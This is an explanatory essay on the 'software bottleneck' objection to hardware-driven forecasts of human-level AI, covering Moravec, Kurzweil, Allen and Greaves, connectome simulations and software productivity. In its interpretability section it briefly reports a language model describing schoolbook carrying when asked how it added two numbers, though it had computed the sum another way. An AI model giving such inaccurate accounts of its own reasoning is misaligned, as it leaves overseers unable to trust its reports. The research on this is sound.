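# The software bottleneck objection to hardware-driven AI forecasts

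## What did the hardware forecasts claim, and what did critics say was missing?

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used trends in computer hardware to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) would match human intelligence. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had begun charting the falling cost of transistors by 1974, and Kurzweil was an inventor who had worked on speech recognition. They estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, projected when a cheap computer could perform as many, and expected human-level AI then or some years later. Critics responded with the software bottleneck objection, which holds that a computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program, that nobody knew what that program was, and that processor prices could not be used to predict when somebody would find out.

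Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, stated the forecasters' argument as two premises. The first is that hardware will provide cheap processing power beyond the brain's within several decades. The second is that, if such power were cheap, somebody would probably develop the software for broadly human-level AI within another two decades. Together, these premises put human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, observed that critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, naming Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers. He called the possible obstacle a "software bottleneck". AI may need rare algorithmic inventions that extra staff cannot speed up, since ten thousand people working for one year probably achieve less than a thousand working for ten.

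Sandberg argued that if hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its builders can afford, with little capacity left to run more copies. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving in the meantime, and whoever finds the program can run many copies at once. Someone who is pessimistic about software should therefore expect human-level AI to arrive later, but more suddenly.

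### Speed, programs and learned content

Moore's law is the hardware trend that people usually cite. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the density of circuitry on a chip would grow exponentially. According to Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the mid-1970s Moore put the doubling time for the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a processor, at 24 months. The forecasts relied on a looser measure, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, which also rises when engineers design better chips. The economist William Nordhaus independently studied a similar measure. His 2001 paper, *The Progress of Computing*, found that performance per inflation-adjusted dollar had improved at least a trillionfold since 1900, and that from 1940 to 2001 it grew by about 55 per cent a year, doubling roughly every 19 months.

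Moravec measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. Kurzweil used "calculations per second". AI researchers now mostly count FLOP, arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The units do not convert exactly, but the brain estimates are so rough that a factor of two or three hardly matters.

A program is the list of instructions that a computer carries out, and running an incorrect program faster does not make it correct. If a payroll program applies the wrong tax rate, a computer twice as fast will produce the same wrong payslips in half the time.

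Some programs also contain a large part that no programmer wrote. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the example of software that reads printed text, which at the end of the 1980s ran on 10-MIPS computers and relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, trainable programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated in 1992, got its word detectors from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. In such systems, people write a learning procedure, which produces the rest from data. "The software" of intelligence may therefore mean the procedure, which can be short, or everything the system has learned, which can be enormous. Much of the dispute depends on which of these people thought was missing.

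### From a brain estimate to a year

Moravec began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second (1,000 million instructions per second, or MIPS). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

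Kurzweil counted connections instead. He assumed 100 billion neurons (nerve cells) with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, giving 2 × 10^16, two hundred times Moravec's figure. By 2005 he was using 10^16, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005). Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and others replied to Moravec in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Sandberg also reached 10^16, by counting signals between clusters of cells in the cortex, and doubted that tissue as specialised as the retina could represent the whole brain. Moravec wrote in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his own estimate had risen from 10^12 in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s, and then to 10^14 when he began to scale up from the retina by volume rather than by number of neurons.

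A spread of a factor of ten thousand sounds fatal to a forecast. It does less damage than one might think, because the forecast depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate. Let *B* be the speed of the brain, *C* the speed that a given sum buys today, and *d* the time in which that speed doubles. Then

waiting time = *d* × log₂(*B*/*C*).

Moravec worked through a case of this kind in the commentary. His imaginary researcher has a 100-MIPS machine, needs 10^8 MIPS, and sees the price of computing halve every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings, so a wait starting in 1998 would end in 2018. With Nordhaus's 19 months per doubling, it would end around 2030. Assuming the brain is a hundred times faster adds fewer than seven doublings, or about seven years at Moravec's pace and ten or eleven at Nordhaus's.

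The published dates fall in the same range. Moravec expected the necessary hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s and in home computers before 2030. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020. His 2001 essay dates the same milestone to around 2020 in the text and to 2023 in the list he derived from his mathematical model.

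### The dates for software

These calculations cover only hardware, and both Moravec and Kurzweil knew that software was needed too. Moravec's 1989 essay *After Life* follows a hardware forecast with the question "what about the software?" Kurzweil's *One Half an Argument*, a 2001 reply on Edge to the computer scientist and prominent critic Lanier, calls brain-level hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition". Kurzweil expected that hardware to cost $1,000 by 2020 and the software to arrive around 2030. He expected the "singularity", defined there as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates biological intelligence, to come later, perhaps in 2040 or 2050. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* kept a gap. It predicted that computers would pass the Turing test (passing for a human in conversation) by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045.

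Kurzweil treated software as a separate problem from hardware speed, and he based his date for solving it, 2030, on progress in neuroscience. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and that within thirty years researchers would have detailed models of the several hundred regions that make up the brain. Engineers could then copy the methods those regions use. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found in its analysis *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that he argues this understanding will grow fast but never measures its growth in years or compares it with the growth of hardware. Readers can redo his hardware calculation, but the software date rests on his judgement of how neuroscience was going.

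Moravec wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the growth of computing power "paces" the arrival of intelligent machines. He reasoned from evolution, which had produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 survival experiments, including failures. He thought engineers could do the same by trial and error, and that a future robot industry would pay for the trials. His timelines were inconsistent. In the commentary he spoke of working towards AI "around 2020", but in the article he estimated that computers would need another half century to overtake people at the skills people are best at, such as movement and social interaction.

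Moravec's examples of progress in step with hardware were chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Hanson, an economist, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought processor speed was the limit there. They had chosen problems where the limit seemed to be how much a program knew, and nobody had a reason to expect performance on those problems to improve with processor speed. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got an enormous computer, but he maintained that under existing conditions computing power determined the rate of progress. When he then produced his twenty-year model, Hanson objected that it left out how many trials AI would take, what each would cost, and how the rate of successful trials depended on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Neither man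 had these figures, which are needed to estimate when the software would be ready.

### Neural networks, training and deep learning

The learning procedure behind most recent AI is the training of neural networks. An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units in layers, on a loose analogy with the brain. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns every negative sum into zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ* computes

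output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*),

where the *w*s are the weights and *b* is one more adjustable number. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. With random weights the whole thing produces noise. Two networks can share every line of code and differ only in their weights, and one will translate French while the other writes computer programs.

Training is the search for good weights. The training program gives the network an example, such as a photograph of a cat, and compares the output with the right answer. A formula turns the difference into a single number, the loss, which is larger when the output is worse. The program then calculates how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It does this efficiently with backpropagation, which applies calculus layer by layer from the output back to the input. The program adjusts each weight slightly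 in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next example, repeating the process millions or billions of times. With text, nobody has to supply the answers, because the network can learn by predicting the next word of existing documents. Developers then test the network on material they kept out of training, because a network can also do well on its training examples by memorising them.

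Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers, but people still design much of the system. They choose the training data, the loss function, and the architecture, which is the number of layers and the pattern of connections between them. Even before training, every architecture makes some solutions easier to reach than others, which researchers call an inductive bias. For example, a network that applies the same few weights to every patch of a picture has a built-in assumption that a cat in the corner looks like a cat in the middle.

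Training a network takes far more computing than using it once, and the brain estimates cover only use. Moravec recognized this difference and imagined factory computers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor, that would do the training and then copy the results into every robot sold. Training that took such a computer a year would take the robot's processor a thousand years. A $1,000 machine with the speed of a brain might therefore be able to run a human-level program but be far too slow to train one.

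Neither forecaster singled out large neural networks as the way to build the AI he predicted. Moravec told his commentators that more specialised designs seemed much better for robots. Kurzweil favoured neural nets and other methods that organise themselves from data, because they can become complex without becoming as fragile as hand-written logic. But in the Edge reply he insisted that the brain "is not one big neural net", and he expected the design to come from studying its many regions.

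### Four forms of the objection

People who said that the software was missing made at least four different claims, and a result can refute one of them without refuting the others.

Lanier complained, in part, that programmers build software too slowly. Kurzweil, replying to Lanier's manifesto, partly agreed. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles every year. At those rates, programmers in 2030 would be about 28 times as productive as in 2001, while hardware would have improved some 500 million times. Lanier's objection is serious if people have to write each new ability by hand, but it would be much weaker if systems gained most of their abilities through training, with little hand-written code, and so improved much faster than programmers' productivity.

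**Nobody understands the mind.** Włodzisław Duch, another of Moravec's commentators, noted that scientists did not yet know many of the brain's connections or the functions of the structures they join. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves later added that such understanding gets harder as it advances, an effect they called the "complexity brake". A system with broad, human-like abilities would count against this form of the objection if its builders had no theory of the brain and could not explain how their own system worked. It would also count against Kurzweil's argument, because he shared the assumption that the software would come chiefly from understanding the brain and disagreed about the speed. Even if the system arrived on the date he predicted, it would not have been developed in the way he used to justify that date.

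Some critics, including Duch, argued that intelligence needs a particular architecture. Duch wrote that speed was one necessary condition and the proper structure of the machine was another. He recalled that the Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences a second its computers would make, but had little to show for it. Telling evidence against this objection would be a fairly uniform network that learns from data the abilities critics said required special built-in machinery. Ablations, in which researchers remove one component and measure what the system loses, are also relevant. The critics would have been right if performance stalled until somebody built the structure in.

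**A decisive idea is missing.** John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, held that the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough. By Moravec's account, McCarthy thought the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, hardware trends had stopped affecting the date of human-level AI before Moravec drew his first chart. It would be evidence against him if developers reached human-level AI by enlarging existing methods, with only routine improvements. This claim is probably the hardest of the four to test, because people can disagree about whether almost any successful method is a breakthrough or a routine improvement. A critic can make it testable by naming in advance something that existing methods will not do at any size.

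## Must we understand the mind before we can build one?

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011) is the best-known defence of the claim that AI must wait until we understand the mind. The article, published in *Technology Review*, attacked Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had set up an institute for brain research in 2003 and later set up one for AI. Allen and Greaves accepted that machines might overtake people one day, and that science would eventually explain the brain, which is a finite physical object. But they thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

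### The case against 2045

Allen and Greaves agreed with Kurzweil that a machine as capable as a person needs better software as well as faster hardware. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs the rest of their argument around three ways of getting that software. Scientists could explain in detail how the brain thinks or copy a brain, or engineers could build something equally capable from scratch. If nobody can finish any of these by 2045, human-level AI will not exist by then.

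Neuroscience would have to accelerate massively to explain the brain on Kurzweil's timetable, and Allen and Greaves saw no sign that science works like that. They argued that progress on the brain is irregular and that discoveries often force researchers to revise what they thought was settled. Their examples included long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connection between neurons that have been active together, and neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to rewire itself with experience. The complexity brake generalises from such cases. Deeper study requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each step is harder than the one before.

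People can copy things they do not understand, but copying a brain may require knowing how it works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes Allen and Greaves, who compared the task to simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. Similarly, a brain scan may show which neurons touch without showing what each one does with the signals it receives.

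Allen and Greaves also offered an explanation for AI's slow progress. Children learn about the world in general and then add specialised knowledge, whereas AI researchers had built systems with deep knowledge of one narrow field and tried to combine them into something general. In extracts on Irving Wladawsky-Berger's technology blog, Allen and Greaves conclude that AI probably needs "some new Nobel-quality theories" and whole new research approaches, and that the complexity brake slows this work too.

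Allen and Greaves's explanation has held up better than their conclusion. Developers of large language models now train a network on an enormous range of text first and on particular tasks afterwards, roughly reversing the order that Allen and Greaves criticized. This change came from training bigger neural networks on more text, rather than from the deeper science of cognition they thought it would require.

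AI Impacts pointed out that the article gives little support for its most disputed claims, about the speed of progress in brain science and in AI. Allen and Greaves did not measure how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go, so their argument does not settle whether it will reach its goal by a particular year. They also wrote that nobody can create the necessary software without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. The bird comparison supports this for copying a brain, but for building AI from scratch they mostly relied on a likeness between AI research and neuroscience, which leaves a gap in the reasoning. Building AI from scratch has since progressed faster than copying a brain.

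### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) answered in the same magazine the following week with *Kurzweil Responds*. He complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read the 2005 book that Allen's title played on. Kurzweil had written the book partly to answer the charge that software is "stuck in the mud". He now added the example of linear programming, a mathematical method for planning, in which better algorithms had brought larger gains than faster processors.

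Kurzweil also addressed the point about unpredictable discoveries. A physicist cannot say where one molecule of a gas will be a second from now, but can predict the pressure of the gas very precisely, because the random movements of many molecules average out. He thought the same was true of technology. Nobody could have predicted who would make which improvement to computers, but the price of computing had fallen along a fairly smooth curve for a century.

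The averaging works because a gas has very many molecules and no single one matters much. Computer hardware is reasonably similar, since many firms improved it in many small ways. But the averaging fails for a science in which everything else depends on a few discoveries, because a handful of random events does not average out to a smooth curve. Kurzweil also had no curve to extend, because nobody has a unit for how much of the brain scientists understand. Computing has a price per operation and brain scanners have a resolution, but sharper scans might not help scientists understand the brain any better.

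The two sides also disagreed about how complicated the brain is. Allen and Greaves had written that evolution shaped every brain structure for a particular function. Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to specify every circuit separately, and that the brain contains repeated circuits. In the cerebellum, which helps people learn skills such as catching a ball, one module with four types of neuron recurs about ten billion times. Kurzweil extended the argument to other regions in a later book. The science writer Matt Ridley, who found the argument persuasive, reports perhaps 300 million copies of certain basic pattern-recognition circuits.

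The biologist PZ Myers had discussed the cerebellum a year earlier, in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He wrote that someone who has worked out how a computer's processor operates can buy the software for it, but nobody sells the brain's software, so scientists would have to work that out too. He did not think that repetition in the brain made this easier.

Neural networks have since proved Kurzweil right that a repetitive design can do very varied work. They are more repetitive than the cerebellum, since many of their units differ only in their weights. But someone who knows how one unit works still knows almost nothing about what a given network does, which was Myers's point.

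Finally, Kurzweil said that engineers need only the brain's principles and can leave out most of its detail. He denied ever proposing to simulate a brain from the bottom up without knowing what its parts were for. He still planned, as he had in 2001, to get the software by studying the brain, and *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reproduces a similar answer. Aircraft are a fair precedent, since their designers used the principle of lift and ignored feathers. But Kurzweil concedes most of Allen and Greaves's point here, because engineers cannot copy principles that nobody has discovered. The dispute is then about how fast neuroscientists will discover them.

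The futurist Lincoln Cannon rejected the assumption, shared by both sides, that we must understand the mind before we can build one. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), he argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. By then, the wiring diagram of one animal's nervous system had been available for 25 years.

### Brains with known wiring

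The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, after cutting worms into very thin slices and tracing the nerve fibres through electron microscope pictures. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another. A cheap computer can store all of this, but nobody has yet turned the connectome into a simulated worm that does everything a living one does. OpenWorm, an open-source project, has been trying since 2011. In 2024 a group at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence got a simulated worm to wriggle towards food, using a model of 136 of the neurons.

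The diagram does not show how strongly a synapse acts, and it does not reliably show whether the synapse excites or quiets the next neuron. It also leaves out signals that travel outside the wiring. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on single neurons in living worms and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch.

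So the bird comparison holds for the worm, but it is less clear that the complexity brake does. The brake is a claim about rising cost, and OpenWorm's delay may partly reflect low spending, since the project relied heavily on volunteers.

The European Union chose the Human Brain Project in 2013 as a ten-year flagship, with a planned budget of about a billion euros. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists supported an open letter criticising the project's aims and management, and its leaders then shifted the emphasis to shared databases and computing tools. The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. In 2015 Markram's own group had published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a tiny piece of rat cortex, but it had inferred most of the connections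 from statistical rules because nobody had mapped them. Bad management may explain some of the failure, but the project is still a warning against expecting supercomputers to make up for missing measurements.

Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and by 2025 other teams had mapped the brain together with the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the brain map into a working simulation. They gave every neuron the same crude rule: add up the incoming signals, let some of the total leak away, and fire above a threshold. They inferred whether each neuron excites or inhibits others from the chemical it releases, which software had already estimated from microscope images. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing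 neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections from the map and used deep learning to estimate the unmeasured quantities, training the model until it could detect motion. Many of the simulated cell types then responded as the real ones had in experiments.

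These results weaken the case against copying. Shiu and his colleagues did not know in detail how each neuron behaves, but this mattered little for simulating feeding. However, a fly also learns, courts and gets hungry, and a simulated feeding reflex does none of that. A human brain also has about 600,000 times as many neurons. The fly work raises a problem for Kurzweil too, because he expected neuroscience to supply the software for AI. Here AI sped up neuroscience, with machine learning tracing the nerve fibres and filling in the missing numbers.

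### Building without a theory

The people who train large language models do not work from a scientific theory of cognition. The training procedure adjusts weights to reduce a loss and contains no account of how people reason.

The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding must come first. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how quickly models' mathematical ability improved. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 one had reportedly solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Events have not contradicted Allen and Greaves's conclusion, which concerned software that could set off a singularity, but their reason for it has failed. They assumed that programmers must understand an ability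 before they can write it into software, and for language, mathematics and much else, programmers never had to write the ability in themselves.

One can reply that training does draw on an understanding of minds, although not a scientific one. The training text contains explanations, arguments and instructions written by an enormous number of people. A network that learns to predict this text can acquire the results of human thought without anyone having explained how thought works. Allen and Greaves's list did not include this way of copying a mind, which copies people's writing rather than their brains. Copying is probably not the whole explanation, because developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and a model can find solutions to these that nobody wrote out.

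The finished system is also poorly understood. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a model made by Anthropic, their employer, adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation approximated the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. They reported that their own method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

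Researchers in this position can read every weight, record the activity of every unit and repeat any run exactly. They have better access than any brain scanner Kurzweil described would give them, but they can still explain only part of what they see. I think this is better evidence for Allen and Greaves's pessimism about brain science than anything in their article.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran a related test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated a 1970s chip playing three old video games and studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience, such as disabling one transistor at a time to see what stopped working. Some transistors mattered only for *Donkey Kong*. These transistors just carry out some elementary step that the game happens to need, but a neuroscientist might conclude that they are specifically for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording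 had complete data on a machine that engineers fully understand, yet their methods did not reveal how it works.

We can therefore build capable systems without understanding the mind, though we may need that understanding to predict what they will do. Developers who cannot explain a model have to find its failings by testing, and tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. This is a serious problem, but it does little to support the software bottleneck objection's claim about when capable AI will arrive, because companies release systems they cannot explain.

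### When each advance takes more effort

Even if nobody needs a theory of the mind, the complexity brake could slow AI in another way. Finding better methods is research, and research may get harder as it goes on. Economists express this with an idea production function, a formula for how much progress a given research effort yields. Let *A* be the level of a technology, for instance the number of transistors on a chip, and let *S* be the research effort. A simple version is

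growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S* / *A*^*β*,

where *α* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is zero, a team of fixed size produces the same percentage growth every year. If *β* is positive, the same team produces less and less growth as the technology advances, which is the complexity brake in numbers.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied this approach to Moore's law. They measured research effort by dividing firms' spending on semiconductor research by the wage of a highly skilled worker. From the early 1970s, the density of transistors doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Over the same period, research effort grew more than eighteenfold, or by nearly 7 per cent a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a *β* of about 0.2. To keep the same pace, each doubling therefore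 took about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before.

Allen and Greaves contrasted the irregular progress of science with the steady trend of Moore's law, but sustaining Moore's law also got harder over time. It continued for over forty years because firms kept adding researchers. The formula implies that with a fixed staff, the pace would have halved after five doublings. So a forecaster who shows that a field gets harder also has to know how fast the research effort will grow and how long anyone can afford it.

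In 2014 Ramez Naam, a novelist and former Microsoft computer scientist, used a similar argument against the idea that AI systems would rapidly design ever better successors. Gwern quotes it at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam compared designing intelligence to computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard, because even with the fastest and least accurate methods, a problem twice as large takes four times as much work. If designing intelligence gets harder at the same rate, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

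Naam's figure of 70 per cent does not follow from his premises. Suppose a team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2, and the difficulty of a design rises with the square of its intelligence. The AI can do twice the team's work, so it can manage a design twice as difficult. That design has an intelligence of 2 × √2, or about 2.8, which is 41 per cent above the AI's own. Naam seems to have got 70 per cent by dividing √2 by 2, which would mean that a designer of intelligence 1 can build only an AI of intelligence 1, although the team in his example built one of intelligence 2.

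His conclusion still holds after the correction, because the next two generations reach about 3.4 and 3.7 and the series never passes 4. In a follow-up post, Naam presented calculations by a reader, Paul Baumbart, in which intelligence levelled off under almost every assumption that made difficulty rise faster than intelligence.

Gwern replied that this reasoning assumes fixed resources, and Naam had noted that the calculations left out new hardware arriving over time. If computing power doubles with every generation, and each doubling doubles what the designers can do, the series runs 2, 4, 8 and so on for as long as computing power keeps doubling. Gwern also objected that a problem can be intractable to solve exactly but easy to solve approximately. Programs have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible, and an AI that designs other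 AIs likewise needs only a good design.

Nobody in 2014 knew how steeply the difficulty rises. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

By 2026, Naam had estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback from AI to its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. Companies can now also expand the research effort by running more copies of a model. Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that many copies working in parallel finish many problems sooner but help much less with the hardest ones, though he had less experimental data on this than he wanted. The economists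 Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, likewise concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Noahpinion also describes a more dramatic estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a report on Anthropic, METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in the company's progress was due to AI. The report relies on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on unpublished data, so outsiders cannot check it. If the guess is right, AI developers can add research effort without hiring people, which the chip makers in Bloom's study could not do.

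## Does the slow progress of software engineering count against fast AI?

Programmers complained about slow progress in their own field long before anyone used it as an argument against Kurzweil. Frederick Brooks, who had led development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, gave the best-known explanation. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single new technology or management method would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. The computing power a dollar could buy had grown about a millionfold over the previous 30 years, doubling every 18 months. Brooks thought hardware was the exception, since no other technology had ever improved so fast.

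### Essential and accidental difficulties

Brooks divided the difficulties of programming into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties belong to the task itself, which is to work out exactly what the program must do in every case and how its parts fit together. Accidental difficulties, such as an awkward programming language or a long wait for a test to run, come from the tools programmers happen to have. In a payroll program, the tax rules are an essential difficulty, and having to write them in the processor's numerical codes is an accidental one.

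If accidental work takes up a fraction *a* of a programmer's time, then a tool that eliminates all of it multiplies productivity by

1 / (1 − *a*).

A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. Brooks thought it was much lower by 1986, because earlier inventions had removed most of the accidental work. High-level languages let people write something closer to algebra than to processor codes, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain. Time-sharing let programmers see results quickly instead of waiting for their turn on the machine. Once a computer responds faster than a person can notice, more speed brings no further benefit of this kind.

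The essential work does not shrink in the same way. Programmers turn any repeated part of a program into a single subroutine, so a larger program has more distinct parts. These parts interact, and complexity grows faster than size. Programmers also have to accommodate the arbitrary rules of various institutions and older computer systems, whereas a physicist can hope to find simple laws underneath a complicated phenomenon.

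Brooks doubted that AI would be the silver bullet. He was writing about speech recognition, image recognition and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human experts). He thought they would help programmers only modestly, because the hard part of building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it".

The Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained instead that programs waste the hardware they run on. Wirth (1995), in *A Plea for Lean Software*, cited the saying that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. The saying is now called Wirth's law, although he credited it to Martin Reiser. Text editors needed about 8,000 bytes of memory around 1970 and a hundred times as much by 1995 to do a similar job. Wirth blamed rushed design and vendors who added almost any feature customers wanted. As a counterexample, he and Jürg Gutknecht had written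 a complete operating system, Oberon, in three years. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes.

Wirth offered his law with some humour, and nobody should take it literally, but it raises a reasonable worry about hardware forecasts. A computer with the speed of a brain is less useful if its software wastes most of that speed. Training neural networks has mostly escaped this problem, because it spends nearly all its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and engineers very carefully tune the few routines that do this. Google's engineers reported in 2022 that they got about 46 per cent of their chips' theoretical peak speed when training the language model PaLM. Losing the other 54 per cent delays a forecast by only slightly more than one doubling, or about two years at Nordhaus's pace.

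### Lanier's argument from bad software

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, used the state of ordinary software to argue against hardware-driven AI forecasts. He expected a cheap computer to become a million times faster within about 30 years. But people did not seem to write software much better as computers got much faster, which he called the "Great Shame of computer science". Somebody would have to write the program that started machines on the way to superhuman intelligence, and he saw no evidence that people could.

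He thought the main reason was brittleness. An overloaded shelf sags before it breaks, but a program with one wrong character may not run at all. Large programs also accumulate legacy code, old code that nobody dares to replace because newer code depends on it. Programmers then spend more and more of their time on incompatibilities between pieces written for different purposes. Competition makes this worse, because programmers in a hurry rarely make the next programmer's work easier.

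Lanier also argued that problems grow along with computers. Suppose the work a program has to do is proportional to *n*^*p*, where *n* is the amount of data, and the computer runs at speed *s*. The running time is then proportional to *n*^*p* / *s*. If the data and the speed both grow by a factor *k*, the running time changes by a factor of

*k*^*p* / *k* = *k*^(*p* − 1).

When *p* is 1, a computer 100 times faster can process 100 times as much data in the same time. When *p* is 2, the algorithm is called quadratic, and the faster computer takes 100 times as long to process the larger data set. A program that looks for duplicates by comparing every file with every other is quadratic. A thousand files make about half a million pairs, and a hundred thousand make about five billion, 10,000 times as many.

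Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It had once taken about an hour, but ten years later a similar program had to run overnight on a much faster laptop. He blamed this partly on hardware, because disk capacity had grown faster than read speed.

This scaling argument works only if the problem keeps growing. People collect more files when they buy bigger disks, but the hardware forecasts had a fixed target, which Moravec put at 100 million MIPS. Steep computing requirements can put human-level AI a long way off, but each doubling of speed still brings it closer.

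Lanier was closer to the truth about training. The computation needed to train a large language model is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. Developers who enlarge a network usually enlarge the text in proportion, so a network ten times the size takes about a hundred times as much computation to train. This is quadratic growth of the kind he described. Developers have handled it partly by spending far more money on chips, which the forecasts did not include because they covered only what a fixed sum would buy.

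### Kurzweil's estimate of programmers' productivity

Kurzweil replied that Lanier had forgotten how bad old computers were. He argued that programs respond slowly because users keep asking for more functions, and that faster hardware would soon remove the delays if they stopped. He also denied that complicated software has to be brittle, citing the programs that land aircraft.

He conceded a 28-fold gain for programmers against about 500 million-fold for hardware from 2001 to 2030, but the hardware figure was high. At Nordhaus's rate of one doubling every 19 months, hardware would improve about 300,000-fold over those 29 years, which is still far more than programmers.

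Kurzweil based his estimate that programmers' productivity doubles every six years on his impression from forty years of developing software. He wrote that three or four people could now do in a few months what had taken at least a dozen people at least a year 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three or four, and the earlier work took a dozen people one year, the work fell from 144 person-months to between 9 and 16. Productivity therefore rose nine to sixteen times, doubling every six to eight years, which roughly agrees with his estimate.

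Brooks's account gives a similar result for an earlier period. He credited high-level languages with a fivefold productivity gain and thought time-sharing and shared toolkits such as Unix had also brought large gains. If time-sharing and toolkits each doubled productivity, the total gain is twentyfold over about 30 years, or a doubling roughly every seven years. But this estimate also rests on the impressions of experienced programmers, and the gains may overlap.

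A proper measurement would need a unit of software, and none of the candidates works well. Counting lines of code rewards long-winded programs. Official statistics for software publishers divide price-adjusted sales by hours worked, so they rise when a firm sells more copies of a program it has already written. Brooks made the same point more hopefully when he noted that *n* users of one program in effect multiply its developers' productivity by *n*. In Kurzweil's best-looking example, a speech recognition package with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, and one with 100,000 words cost $50 in 2001. Selling to a mass market probably accounts for much of that fall in price.

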